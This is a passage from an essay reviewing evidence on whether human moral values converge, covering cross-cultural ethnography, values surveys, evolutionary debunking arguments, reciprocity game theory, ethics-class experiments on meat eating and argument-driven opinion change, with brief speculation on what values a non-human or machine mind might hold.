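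The researchers looked for counterexamples in an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' first-hand accounts of particular societies. Their sample of 60 societies from six regions was designed to limit Galton's problem. In each society, at least one trained ethnographer who knew the local language had stayed for more than a year. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs about morality. Two of the researchers read them all and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the paragraphs that seemed relevant.

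In 961 of the 962 observations, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception was in Chuuk, an island group in the Pacific, where an ethnographer wrote that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs describe the same islanders as approving of respect for property.

| Behaviour | Problem of cooperation | Societies with evidence of praise (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
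| Respecting others' property | Disputes over things someone already holds | 54 |
| Helping kin | Sharing resources among relatives | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Coordinating for mutual benefit | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | Free-riding on other people's help | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | Avoiding fights by giving way | 35 |
| Being brave | Avoiding fights by showing strength | 32 |
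| Dividing a disputed resource | Bargaining over shares | 9 |

The figure for dividing resources is low, but the 51 societies not counted may still have valued fairness. The coders counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, which left out much general praise for sharing. The ethnographers had not set out to record these seven values, and the coders found more of them in societies with more paragraphs in the archive.

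The near-perfect score is partly due to the method. A mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and the words "theft" and "cowardice" already imply disapproval. Even so, if some society had despised people for looking after their relatives, an anthropologist who lived there for a year would probably have noticed and written about it.

The study did not follow any society over time, so its result shows existing agreement, not moral convergence. The result is also poor evidence of shared reasoning, since people would very likely praise those who help their kin even if no one had ever reasoned about it.

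Societies that share these values can also still disagree about much of what people have fought over. Curry and colleagues note that societies varied in who could own what, and that some allowed people to own other people. A slaveholding society and an abolitionist one can therefore both praise respect for property. The coders recorded only whether people praised a behaviour, not how strongly they praised it or how they ranked it against other values, but they had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. In a comment published with the paper, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi later said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father.

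People who use the same moral word can also mean different things by it. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on the paper, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and then chose how to split the earnings. The player who had worked more thought a three-to-one split was fairer, while the one who had worked less thought an equal split was. An ethnographer could truthfully have written that both valued fairness, even though they disagreed about which split was fairer.

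### How much intentions matter

Lawyers and philosophers in the West usually treat a deliberate harm as much worse than an accidental one, and many psychologists took this to be universal in moral judgement. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

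Each participant heard four short stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. The researchers varied whether the act was deliberate or accidental, or whether the person had a motive for or against it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

Across all ten societies, a deliberate or motivated act had about five times the odds of being rated one step harsher on the five-point scale. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but it was not significant overall among the Himba, who are herders in Namibia, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 20 for theft but only by about 1.5 for breaking a food taboo. For poisoning a well, which participants considered the most harmful act, intent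 made a large difference in the two Western societies and little or none among the Himba, on Yasawa or among the Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in Tanzania.

In a further set of stories, participants in virtually every society judged a blow much more leniently if the person struck in self-defence, or to get at a bucket and put out a fire. Participants in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa also made large allowances for insanity and honest mistakes, but those on Yasawa made none. No society treated a different moral code as an excuse, and participants judged a man no more leniently if he sincerely believed that it was praiseworthy to hit the weak to toughen them up.

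Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere can reason about intentions but do not always do so when making moral judgments. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a reply to the study, accepts this but treats it as common sense, since attention to intentions can be universal and still show itself differently from place to place. Astuti and Bloch (2015) give an example in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*. People in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet they understand that the couple did not mean it. They are thinking about blame and, separately, about what would become of a society in which incest happened. Westerners also judge by outcomes in some contexts, such as speeding, which is an offence whether or not the driver meant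 to speed.

A shared tendency can produce disagreement. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people condemned a wrong less severely if it had happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. If people everywhere defer to their own authorities, they will judge the same act differently wherever the authorities differ.

### Values that have moved apart

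The best data on whether societies are becoming more alike come from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. They converted the answers to the 40 values questions included in every round to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated each country's average. They then measured how widely the averages were spread in each round, treating a growing spread as a sign that countries were diverging.

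They found divergence on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on those about personal freedom and obedience. Between the first and last rounds, the spread grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent for euthanasia and by 42 per cent for the importance of teaching children to obey. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

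Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. If Hong Kong later catches up, this divergence will have been a stage in a convergence that started earlier in some places than in others. Jackson and Medvedev did find that the divergence had slowed. In 33 countries with data for three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. That is compatible with either a coming convergence or lasting differences between countries.

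Meanwhile, the values of neighbouring countries have become more alike. The association between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled over the period, from 0.16 to 0.35 on a standardised scale. Neighbours may have influenced one another, or their circumstances may have become more similar. Wealth alone does not fully explain the pattern. Richer countries in Europe had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant such association in Asia or Africa.

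These results count against the view that reflection is steadily bringing people into moral agreement, but they cover only four decades and 40 questions. Some of the questions, such as those about confidence in churches, are hardly moral. The survey also concentrates on matters that people still dispute. It includes no question about whether slavery is acceptable, for example, so it would not detect a convergence that was complete before 1981.

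### Philosophers' theories and verdicts

If reflection leads people to the same moral views, one might look for agreement among philosophers, whose work involves such reflection. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey had about a hundred philosophical questions and was completed by 1,785 philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English. In one question, they were asked to choose between three families of ethical theory. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists hold that duties and rights can forbid an act even if it would have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do.

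PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that no single ethical theory has majority support among philosophers. Virtue ethics was accepted by 37 per cent, deontology by 32 and consequentialism by 31, including some who accepted more than one. Only 25, 20 and 21 per cent respectively accepted only that theory, and the remaining third gave some other answer, often a combination. Philosophers agreed rather more about whether moral facts exist, with 62 per cent favouring moral realism and 26 per cent antirealism.

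The philosophers agreed even more on some practical questions. Among those who answered, 82 per cent thought abortion in the first trimester permissible and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. But they split over food, with 48 per cent accepting eating meat, 26 per cent favouring vegetarianism and 18 per cent veganism. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, and 63 per cent would divert it. When the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, 56 per cent opposed pushing him and 22 per cent favoured it.

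Three-quarters of philosophers oppose capital punishment, but they share no moral theory from which they could all have derived that view. Perhaps each of the main theories supports the same verdict. Or perhaps philosophers are surer of the verdict than of any theory, and pick or adjust their theories to fit it. In that case, their confidence might come from careful thought about executions, from feelings that most humans have, or from the opinions of other academics. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but the split over theories does suggest that years of argument need not bring people to the same principles.

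### What natural selection favoured

People agree most widely on simple matters such as looking after relatives and returning favours. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) offers an explanation that needs neither argument nor social pressure. Creatures that saw danger to their lives as a reason to run towards it, or felt moved to attack their young, left fewer descendants than those with the opposite inclinations. Over many generations, natural selection would therefore have produced a population inclined to value some things and not others.

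Street lists six judgements that people make in nearly every culture, including that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, that someone's kindness is a reason to be kind in return, and that someone's deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish him. She then reverses each one. It is logically possible to think that we owe more to strangers than to our children, or that kindness calls for revenge, but hardly anybody does. Evolutionary biology explains why. Helping relatives spreads shared genes, and helping those who help in return benefits the helper over time.

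In her account, selection worked on basic evaluative tendencies, which are older and simpler than moral beliefs. Such a tendency is an unreflective pull towards some response, like the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks. Chimpanzees seem to feel a pull to help those that have groomed them or shared food with them. Language and reflection came much later and made it possible to endorse such a pull as a reason or to reject it. She does not claim that people inherit moral beliefs, and genetic differences probably have little to do with whether a person today accepts that "one ought to help those who help you".

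Street argues that if the basic tendencies had been different, our considered judgements would have differed too. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the cubs' mothers soon accept those males as mates. An intelligent species that had evolved with tendencies like these might not regard infanticide as we do. Intelligent creatures descended from something like ants or bees might care about their own survival only as far as it served the colony.

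Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and that not every human trait is an adaptation. Her account also explains some kinds of agreement better than others. Human genes can hardly have changed enough between 1981 and 2022 to explain why Australians came to accept divorce. At most, selection explains why Australians could be moved by an unhappy couple's suffering or their children's welfare.

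### Similar problems, similar norms

The seven behaviours in the study of 60 societies also fit an explanation that doesn't depend on genes. People everywhere have to divide food, settle quarrels and keep others from taking without giving back. Only a few arrangements solve these problems well, so societies that never met could each arrive at them by trial and error or deliberate design. Philosophers call this a functional explanation because it explains a norm by what the norm does. Curry and colleagues combine the two explanations and treat morality as a mixture of instincts, intuitions, inventions and institutions.

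Reciprocity is the easiest case to work through. Suppose two neighbours can each help with the other's harvest or stay at home. If both help, each gains 3. If neither helps, each gains 1. If only one helps, the helper gains nothing and the other gains 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each neighbour does better by staying at home, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other helps, 1 instead of 0 if not). Two self-interested neighbours will therefore both stay at home and gain 1 each, although they could have gained 3 each by helping.

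Now suppose that after each harvest there is a probability w that they will face the same choice again. One neighbour follows a rule called tit-for-tat, which is to help the first time and after that to do whatever the other did last time. The other neighbour can always help, never help, or alternate between staying at home and helping. The expected totals are:

- always help: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)
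- never help: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)
- alternate: 5 + 0 + 5w² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − w²)

| Response to tit-for-tat | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 3.75 | 6.00 | 30.00 |
| Never help | 5.25 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
| Alternate | 5.21 | 6.67 | 26.32 |

Against tit-for-tat, always helping beats never helping once w, the chance that the two players will meet again, exceeds 1/2. It beats alternating between helping and not helping once w exceeds 2/3, and above that point no strategy does better. Neighbours who expect to share many harvests therefore have a selfish reason to help each other, while strangers who will probably never meet again do not.

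Repetition makes reciprocity possible but does not guarantee it. If one neighbour never helps, whatever the other does, the other's best reply is never to help either, even at w = 0.9. Two villages in identical circumstances could therefore settle into opposite habits. The functional account explains why reciprocity is common and why it lasts where people have adopted it, but not how they come to adopt it.

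The example also assumes that each neighbour can hurt the other by withholding help. Suppose one of them is strong enough to take part of the other's crop by force, so that he gains 2.5 instead of 1 when neither helps. He now has a selfish reason to keep helping only if w is at least 0.8. If he is so strong that he gains 4 when neither helps, he does better by never helping, however many harvests lie ahead. The weaker neighbour can no longer deter him by threatening to stop helping, because he gains more when neither helps than when both do.

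Game theorists find the same dependence on power in bargaining. In one standard solution, two parties divide a disputed resource in proportion to their power, so they divide it equally only if they are equally powerful. When power is very unequal, deferring to the stronger side can avoid a fight, which may be why respect for superiors is on the list of seven.

The economist Herbert Gintis, another commentator on the study, suggests that lethal weapons may have given early humans roughly equal power. Once hunters had such weapons, any man could kill any other, for instance in his sleep, so the strongest could no longer rule by strength alone and leaders had to persuade people. If Gintis is right, human egalitarianism comes partly from how vulnerable human bodies are to weapons.

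The functional account is harder to apply outside such cases. In his comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people everywhere also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, and says that someone outraged by a man having sex with a pig is hardly upset that the man is a bad cooperator. Curry and colleagues reply that many sexual rules may prove to serve cooperation. They also say that people condemn cooperative behaviour only when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. Because there is so much freedom to decide which cooperation is larger, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

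Bloom raises the further problem that rats and dogs cooperate too, presumably without any idea of right and wrong. The benefits of reciprocity give an agent an instrumental reason to return favours, but they do not explain why people think they ought to, or feel guilty when nobody has caught them. Natural selection may explain this. A creature that simply cared about returning favours would have gained the benefits without having to calculate them. If so, our ancestors came to value returning favours for its own sake because doing so helped their genes spread.

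### Whether evolved values could still be true

Moral realists have to explain how values shaped by natural selection relate to the moral facts. Street argues that they have no good answer. If selection had nothing to do with the moral facts, it could have led us to them only by an extraordinary coincidence. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

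In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain debunking arguments with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it.

One objection is that people can notice an inherited bias and correct for it by reasoning. Street replies that reflecting on values always means testing some values against others, together with the non-moral facts. If selection distorted all the values we started with, we are correcting distorted values with other distorted values. People who reasoned carefully from the same inherited values would then be like the chicken-sexers who all judge by strut.

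The realist can instead hold that selection did lead us towards moral truth. Derek Parfit suggested that, just as cheetahs were selected for speed, humans may have been selected for the ability to respond to reasons. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis competing with others. She argues that moral judgements were useful because they led our ancestors to act in ways that helped them reproduce, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. She considers this hypothesis simpler and clearer because it explains the same facts without assuming independent moral truths.

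Moral realists need to show that moral beliefs helped our ancestors because they were true, just as seeing leopards helped them because the leopards were there. But a mother who felt she ought to feed her child would have had more surviving children whether or not it was true that she ought to.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing tracking theories of morality*, defends the realist by arguing that the three main objections to a tracking relation between moral attitudes and moral facts all fail, so the relation is less implausible than most people have assumed. One way to make it plausible is to identify moral facts with natural ones. If an act's goodness consists in, say, helping people live well together, then goodness has effects in the world, and creatures that could detect it might well have done better. Street argues that any version of this view that is realist in her sense faces the same dilemma.

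Other realists look for an indirect connection between evolved moral beliefs and moral truth. David Enoch proposes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures that valued survival and the things that promote it, so it pushed them roughly towards the truth without being sensitive to it. Critics object that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is the kind of value judgement in doubt. He could reply that we cannot defend any belief without assuming some others of the same kind, just as we check our eyesight partly by looking.

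As Dale and Saad describe it, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution casts doubt on egoism but not on universal benevolence. They think natural selection is unlikely to have favoured equal concern for distant strangers, so people who arrive at it have probably done so by reasoning. But a religion preached to everyone, or an empire that needed its subjects to get along, might also have spread concern for strangers.

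### What a mind with another origin would value

These explanations make different predictions about an intelligent mind that did not descend from social apes. In Street's view, its values would depend on what had shaped it. If it came from a species that raised its young and lived among neighbours who remembered favours, it would probably share several of her six judgements, but fewer if the species were more like lions or bees. A mind that no such selection had shaped would have no particular reason to hold any of them, unless it had learned them from us. Reflection would make its values more consistent but would not replace them with ours.

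Street is an antirealist, so she need not call such a mind mistaken. Dale and Saad compare her position to the ordinary view of etiquette. If people had developed different attitudes to table manners, the facts about good manners would have been different too.

On the functional account, whether a mind has reason to return favours depends more on its situation than on its ancestry. Any agent that expects to deal repeatedly with others, can recognise them and stands to lose if they stop cooperating has an instrumental reason to reciprocate. This should hold for an alien or a machine as much as for a human. But an agent that reciprocated only for this reason would stop once its partners could no longer help or harm it. People often keep caring about those who can do nothing for them, such as the dying, and another mind would need a reason other than expected benefit to do the same.

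Moral realists would differ on whether another kind of mind would come to agree with us. If humans can grasp moral truth because selection favoured an ability to respond to reasons, as Parfit suggested, then another mind will grasp it only if something in its own origin favoured a similar ability. If Enoch is right, selection led us towards moral truth because what it favoured happened to be good, and a process that favoured something else might lead a mind elsewhere. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's position gives the most reason to expect agreement. If reasoning alone can show that a stranger's suffering matters as much as one's own, then any sufficiently able reasoner could discover this, even one whose origins involved neither kinship nor reciprocity.

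## Moral argument and private reflection

Reasoning could explain some features of moral change that natural selection and the need to cooperate don't explain well. People have come to care about groups with little power to reward or punish them, such as slaves on another continent, and their concern has widened on several issues at once. A person who reasons has grounds for both changes. If she thinks her neighbour's suffering matters, she needs a reason to think a stranger's doesn't, and the same applies to the suffering of women, foreigners and animals.

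The psychologist Steven Pinker credits many past moral improvements to better thinking across the whole population, not just among a few outstanding minds. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell expect moral changes to last longer when people adopt them for reasons than when they copy them from prestigious figures. Someone who understands why she holds a view can keep it when fashions change. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, call Kumar and Campbell's theory the most developed account of how reasoning might cause moral progress, but argue that nobody has yet shown it to be true.

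### Consistency reasoning

At the centre of the theory is what Campbell and Kumar call consistency reasoning. It compares particular cases and needs no general theory of ethics. Take a woman who hates dog-fighting but buys cheap pork:

1. She makes a judgment about one case. Dog-fighting is wrong, she thinks, because it makes animals suffer for people's enjoyment.
2. She comes across a case that seems similar by her own standards. Pigs on factory farms suffer too, and people eat them largely because they enjoy the taste.
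3. She looks for a morally relevant difference that would justify judging the two cases differently.
4. If she can't find one, she either revises the judgment she finds harder to defend or puts up with being inconsistent.

Campbell and Kumar think that people often dislike this kind of inconsistency enough to change their minds. But the method does not determine which view they will change. The woman faces three claims that cannot all be true:

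- Dog-fighting is wrong.
- Factory farming is not wrong.
- There is no morally relevant difference between them.

Someone who objects to dog-fighting but eats pork could make her views consistent in several ways. She might give up pork, or decide that she has been sentimental about dogs and that dog-fighting is no worse than eating pork. Or she might think harder and find a difference, for example that spectators at a dog fight enjoy the violence itself, while a diner would be just as happy if the pig had lived well. Her choice depends on how strongly she holds each claim, and so partly on the feelings and upbringing she brought to the question. Someone who had never objected to dog-fighting would have no inconsistency to resolve.

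Kumar and Campbell reply that accurate information moves consistency reasoning towards equality. Some of this information is about what people are like. A man who would bar women from medicine because he thinks they can't do the work loses his reason for treating them differently when he sees them do it. Other information is about how people or animals are treated, such as what happens inside a factory farm. People who exclude others have often relied on false beliefs about them, which is a good reason to expect consistency reasoning to lead towards equality.

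Facts cannot settle every such case, however. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) presents Peter Singer's widening circle as an inference: we should respect the interests of people in our tribe, there is no morally relevant difference between them and outsiders, and so we should respect the interests of outsiders too. The claim that there is no relevant difference is not a truth of logic. A tribalist who thinks that tribal membership is the relevant difference may have made no factual mistake, and his views are consistent.

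Campbell and Kumar cite experiments with trolley problems as evidence that people do reason this way. People who consider pushing a man into the trolley's path before they consider diverting the trolley are more likely to rate the two acts alike than people who see the cases in the opposite order. Campbell and Kumar infer that these people saw no relevant difference and adjusted one judgment to match the other. Rehren and Blunden object that psychologists have other explanations for the effect, and that we may learn little about slavery or prejudice from trolley problems. They also object that the shift in one of the main studies was only about half a point on a seven-point scale.

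The order effect is also awkward for Campbell and Kumar even if they have explained it correctly, because it would mean that people resolve an inconsistency differently depending on which case they met first. Philosophical training doesn't prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that professional philosophers are prone to the same effect.

### What an ethics class changes

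Many people say that an argument changed how they live. The primatologist Jane Goodall says she became a vegetarian after reading Singer's *Animal Liberation*. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer report an experiment on whether such arguments affect ordinary students. In four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, about half of the students read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The rest read and discussed an article in which Singer condemned spending money on luxuries instead of giving it to charity.

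In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The difference on the seven-point scale was 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 campus purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases large enough to be a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had predicted that the class would not detectably change what students bought, while his two co-authors had predicted that it would.

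The discussion leaders in the meat group were all vegetarians, and many students had watched an optional film with footage from factory farms. Students might have been copying a teacher they liked or reacting to the footage. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tested both possibilities with 730 new students, most of whom had teachers who ate meat. Only half of the discussion groups saw the film. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and it rose as much without the film as with it. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of the students' purchases, and it fell by a similar amount among students whose teachers were not vegetarians. Among students who had not seen the film, it fell less, from 30 to 25 per cent, and the change was barely significant.

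These are the best experiments on whether moral argument changes what people do, and they show that reading and discussion can shift views on a real moral question. They do not show that the quality of the argument was responsible, because the students had also heard each other's opinions. At the end of the second study's discussions, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. The share who pledged ranged from 5 per cent in one group to 79 per cent in another, although all of them had read the same article. One teacher reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

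In the first study, Singer's argument against luxuries did not have similar success. Students who read it were a quarter of a standard deviation less inclined to give up luxuries than those who had read about meat. Perhaps they found a flaw in the argument or disliked how much they would have to give up.

Such changes may also fade. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors describe a similar experiment in which Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante taught economics students about the effects of meat on health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of the students' purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

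Even students who accepted the conclusion followed it only loosely. After the second study's classes, meat made up 20 per cent of purchases by students who called eating it unethical and 26 per cent of purchases by the others. Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, yet they report eating it about as often. This is evidence that step 5 of the argument about machines, the move from moral conclusions to changed goals, is hard even for people who want to be good.

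### Reflection in the laboratory

Psychologists have also tried to isolate reflection from the other influences in a classroom. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene reported an experiment that comes close to the test of sensitivity to argument described earlier. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and no ill effects. Most people condemn this at once. Some participants then read a fairly strong defence, that our disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects and so has no bearing on a case where none could occur. Others read a weak one, that the act would add to the love in the world. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only when the researchers made them wait before answering, so people who had time to think could apparently tell a better argument from a worse one.

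Reasons had less effect in *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), a series of studies in which participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both. Those who read only opposing reasons were somewhat more likely to switch than those who read only supporting ones, but the effect was small and most people kept their original choice. Participants also tended to rate reasons for their own choice as better. If people judge arguments by whether they already like the conclusions, even long reflection may not improve their views.

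It is unclear whether reflection moves people in any particular direction. In another of Paxton's experiments, people who had first worked through puzzles with tempting wrong answers were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 44 papers, with 14,003 participants, in which researchers had encouraged or hindered reflection, for example with distractions or time limits. On average, reflection moved people slightly towards sacrificing one for several, but the effect was not statistically significant. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, by contrast, students who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral rules than students who relied on intuition.

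People's moral judgments shift over time, but not always because of arguments. Rehren (2020) asked people the same moral questions on different occasions and found that reasons could not easily explain the changes in their answers.

### Reasoning alone and in company

In most of these experiments, one person considers a set of reasons alone. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think human reasoning works worst in this setting. Their book *The Enigma of Reason* argues that reasoning evolved mainly to help us justify ourselves to other people, persuade them and judge whether to believe what they tell us. It would therefore make sense for us to be lazy about our own arguments and demanding about other people's. Someone who thinks alone mostly finds more support for what she already believes. When she argues with someone who disagrees, each looks for flaws the other has missed.

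In their chapter *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, Mercier and Sperber say they think people use private reasoning to excuse what they wanted to do anyway, but that a good argument from someone else can still change their minds. They don't accept that morality is an exception. They reject both the view that solitary reflection can overcome intuition in ethics even if it fails elsewhere and the view that moral intuitions are so strong that even good arguments from other people have no effect.

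If people reason best in company, their reasoning is harder to separate from social pressure, because in company they can also win approval or lose friends. An isolated reasoner would escape that pressure but would have to think of its own objections. Humans are bad at that, but a mind without our bias towards our own views might not be.

### Why some opinions gain ground

Argument could also change a whole society even if it rarely changed anyone's mind on a given day. Pontus Strimling and Kimmo Eriksson have developed a theory of how this might happen, starting from the idea that people defend moral opinions by appealing to a few basic concerns. They call arguments "individualizing" if they appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, which are about what happens to individuals, and "binding" if they appeal to loyalty, authority or purity, which are about holding a group or tradition together.

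Surveys suggest that individualizing arguments appeal to most people, while binding arguments appeal only to some. The theory simplifies this by dividing people into "liberals", who respond only to individualizing arguments, and "conservatives", who respond equally to both kinds. An opinion has the argument advantage if individualizing arguments support it better than they support its opposite. On gay marriage, for example, supporters usually cite fairness and liberty, while opponents cite purity and authority, so acceptance has the argument advantage.

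Suppose a society has 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group accepts gay marriage. In each round of discussion, one person in five hears an argument for the opinion of a randomly chosen member of the society. About 50 liberals who reject gay marriage hear an argument for it, and about 50 who accept it hear one against. If an argument for acceptance persuades half of those liberals and an argument against persuades a tenth, 25 switch to acceptance and 5 switch away, which leaves 520 liberals in favour. Among conservatives, both kinds of argument persuade half of those who hear them, so 25 switch each way and the number in favour stays at 500.

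In the next round, 51 per cent of the whole population accepts gay marriage, so people hear slightly more arguments for it than against it. About 19 more liberals and one more conservative come to accept it. The liberals move because they find the arguments for it more appealing, and the conservatives follow because they hear those arguments more often.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, state this as a pair of equations. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion with the advantage, *q* the share of liberals in the population, and *p* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c* the share of everyone who holds it. Let *d* be the chance of hearing an argument in a given round, *s* the chance that an argument persuades someone to whom it appeals, and *a* the size of the advantage, between 0 and 1. Then in each round:

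- change in *l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]
- change in *c* = *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

In the example, *d* is 0.2, *s* is 0.5, *a* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5. If liberals and conservatives start with the same level of support, the change among liberals reduces to *dsal*(1 − *l*), which is positive whether 10 or 90 per cent of people hold the opinion. The model therefore predicts that opinion will move in the same direction in different societies, whatever most people in each one currently think, which is the pattern a test of local majorities would look for.

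Strimling and his colleagues first applied the model to the United States and Britain, where its predictions were highly accurate. Support for same-sex marriage grew quickly, while opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography moved more slowly. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling attributes the slower change to powerful arguments on both sides. The 2025 study covered 33 issues in 94 societies. To measure each opinion's advantage, the researchers asked people in Greece and the United States which arguments supported it. Around the world, opinions with a larger advantage tended to gain more ground, and the pattern was stronger in societies that relied more on individualizing arguments.

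This could also partly explain why Jackson and Medvedev found countries growing apart, since opinion would move fastest in societies that were already more liberal.

The evidence for the model's psychological assumptions is weaker. Strimling and colleagues concede that early experiments on which arguments persuade liberals and conservatives had mixed results. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues. In *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, published by the Institute for Futures Studies, Strimling says that arguments about care and fairness can persuade both groups, while conservative arguments mostly persuade people who are already conservative.

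If the theory is right, argument drives moral convergence, but not necessarily by showing people what is true. In the model, a bad argument about fairness is as persuasive as a good one, and conservatives move towards whatever they hear most often. Opinion moves in a liberal direction because nearly everyone cares about harm and fairness, while fewer people care about purity and authority. If enough people responded only to binding arguments, such as those about purity and authority, opinion could move the other way.

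### Whether reasoning has caused moral progress

Rehren and Blunden argue that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They mean reasoning as a direct cause, where large numbers of people change their views by reasoning. They set aside the possibility that a few people reason their way to a view and everyone else adopts it from them.

Historians can often show that a society became better informed about some group and that it came to treat the group better. Rehren and Blunden point out that we can learn little about individuals from this. Suppose that over 30 years, 400 people in a town of 1,000 learn that a despised minority is as capable as anyone else, and 400 come to support equal rights for it. If the two changes were unrelated, we would still expect about 160 people to have made both. To connect learning with moral change, a historian would need to show that clearly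 more than 160 people had made both.

It also matters which change comes first. People who meet members of another group tend to become less prejudiced, but becoming less prejudiced may also make people more willing to meet them. A common cause, such as education, growing wealth or pressure to conform, might lead people both to learn the facts and to change their moral views.

Even if information were proven to change people's moral views, this would not show that they had reasoned. Learning how a group suffers may simply make people feel sorry for them. Research suggests that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge.

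To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, recording what they believed about the facts, when they reasoned about a moral question, what they concluded and whether the conclusion lasted. No such records exist for the abolition of slavery or any other past case that Rehren and Blunden know of, so they consider the historical argument unworkable for now. They are more hopeful about experiments. Small effects in the laboratory could add up to large changes if people reason about moral questions often and the effects persist, but nobody has measured either.

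Their criticism of the historical evidence is convincing, but "no idea" is too strong. The experiments on meat show that reading and discussion can change many people's opinions on a contested moral issue, and one experiment rules out the teacher's example as the sole cause. These results should raise our confidence in reasoning a little, even though the effects may fade and other students' opinions may have contributed.

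Rehren and Blunden focus on direct causes, so they also leave out cases like the pamphlet against a cruel practice. In such cases, argument persuades only the first few hundred people, but it might persuade a machine too.

### Thinkers ahead of their time

In a sermon from around 380, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, attacked slaveholding itself, not just cruelty to slaves. Gregory argued that God made human beings in his own image and gave them freedom, so nobody could have the right to sell a person or enough money to buy one. About 1,400 years later, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a long essay against punishing sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. He examined the harms blamed on it, such as a fall in the population, and concluded that none justified the law. He kept the essay to himself, and scholars did not publish it in full until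 1978, after Parliament had legalised sex between men in England and Wales.

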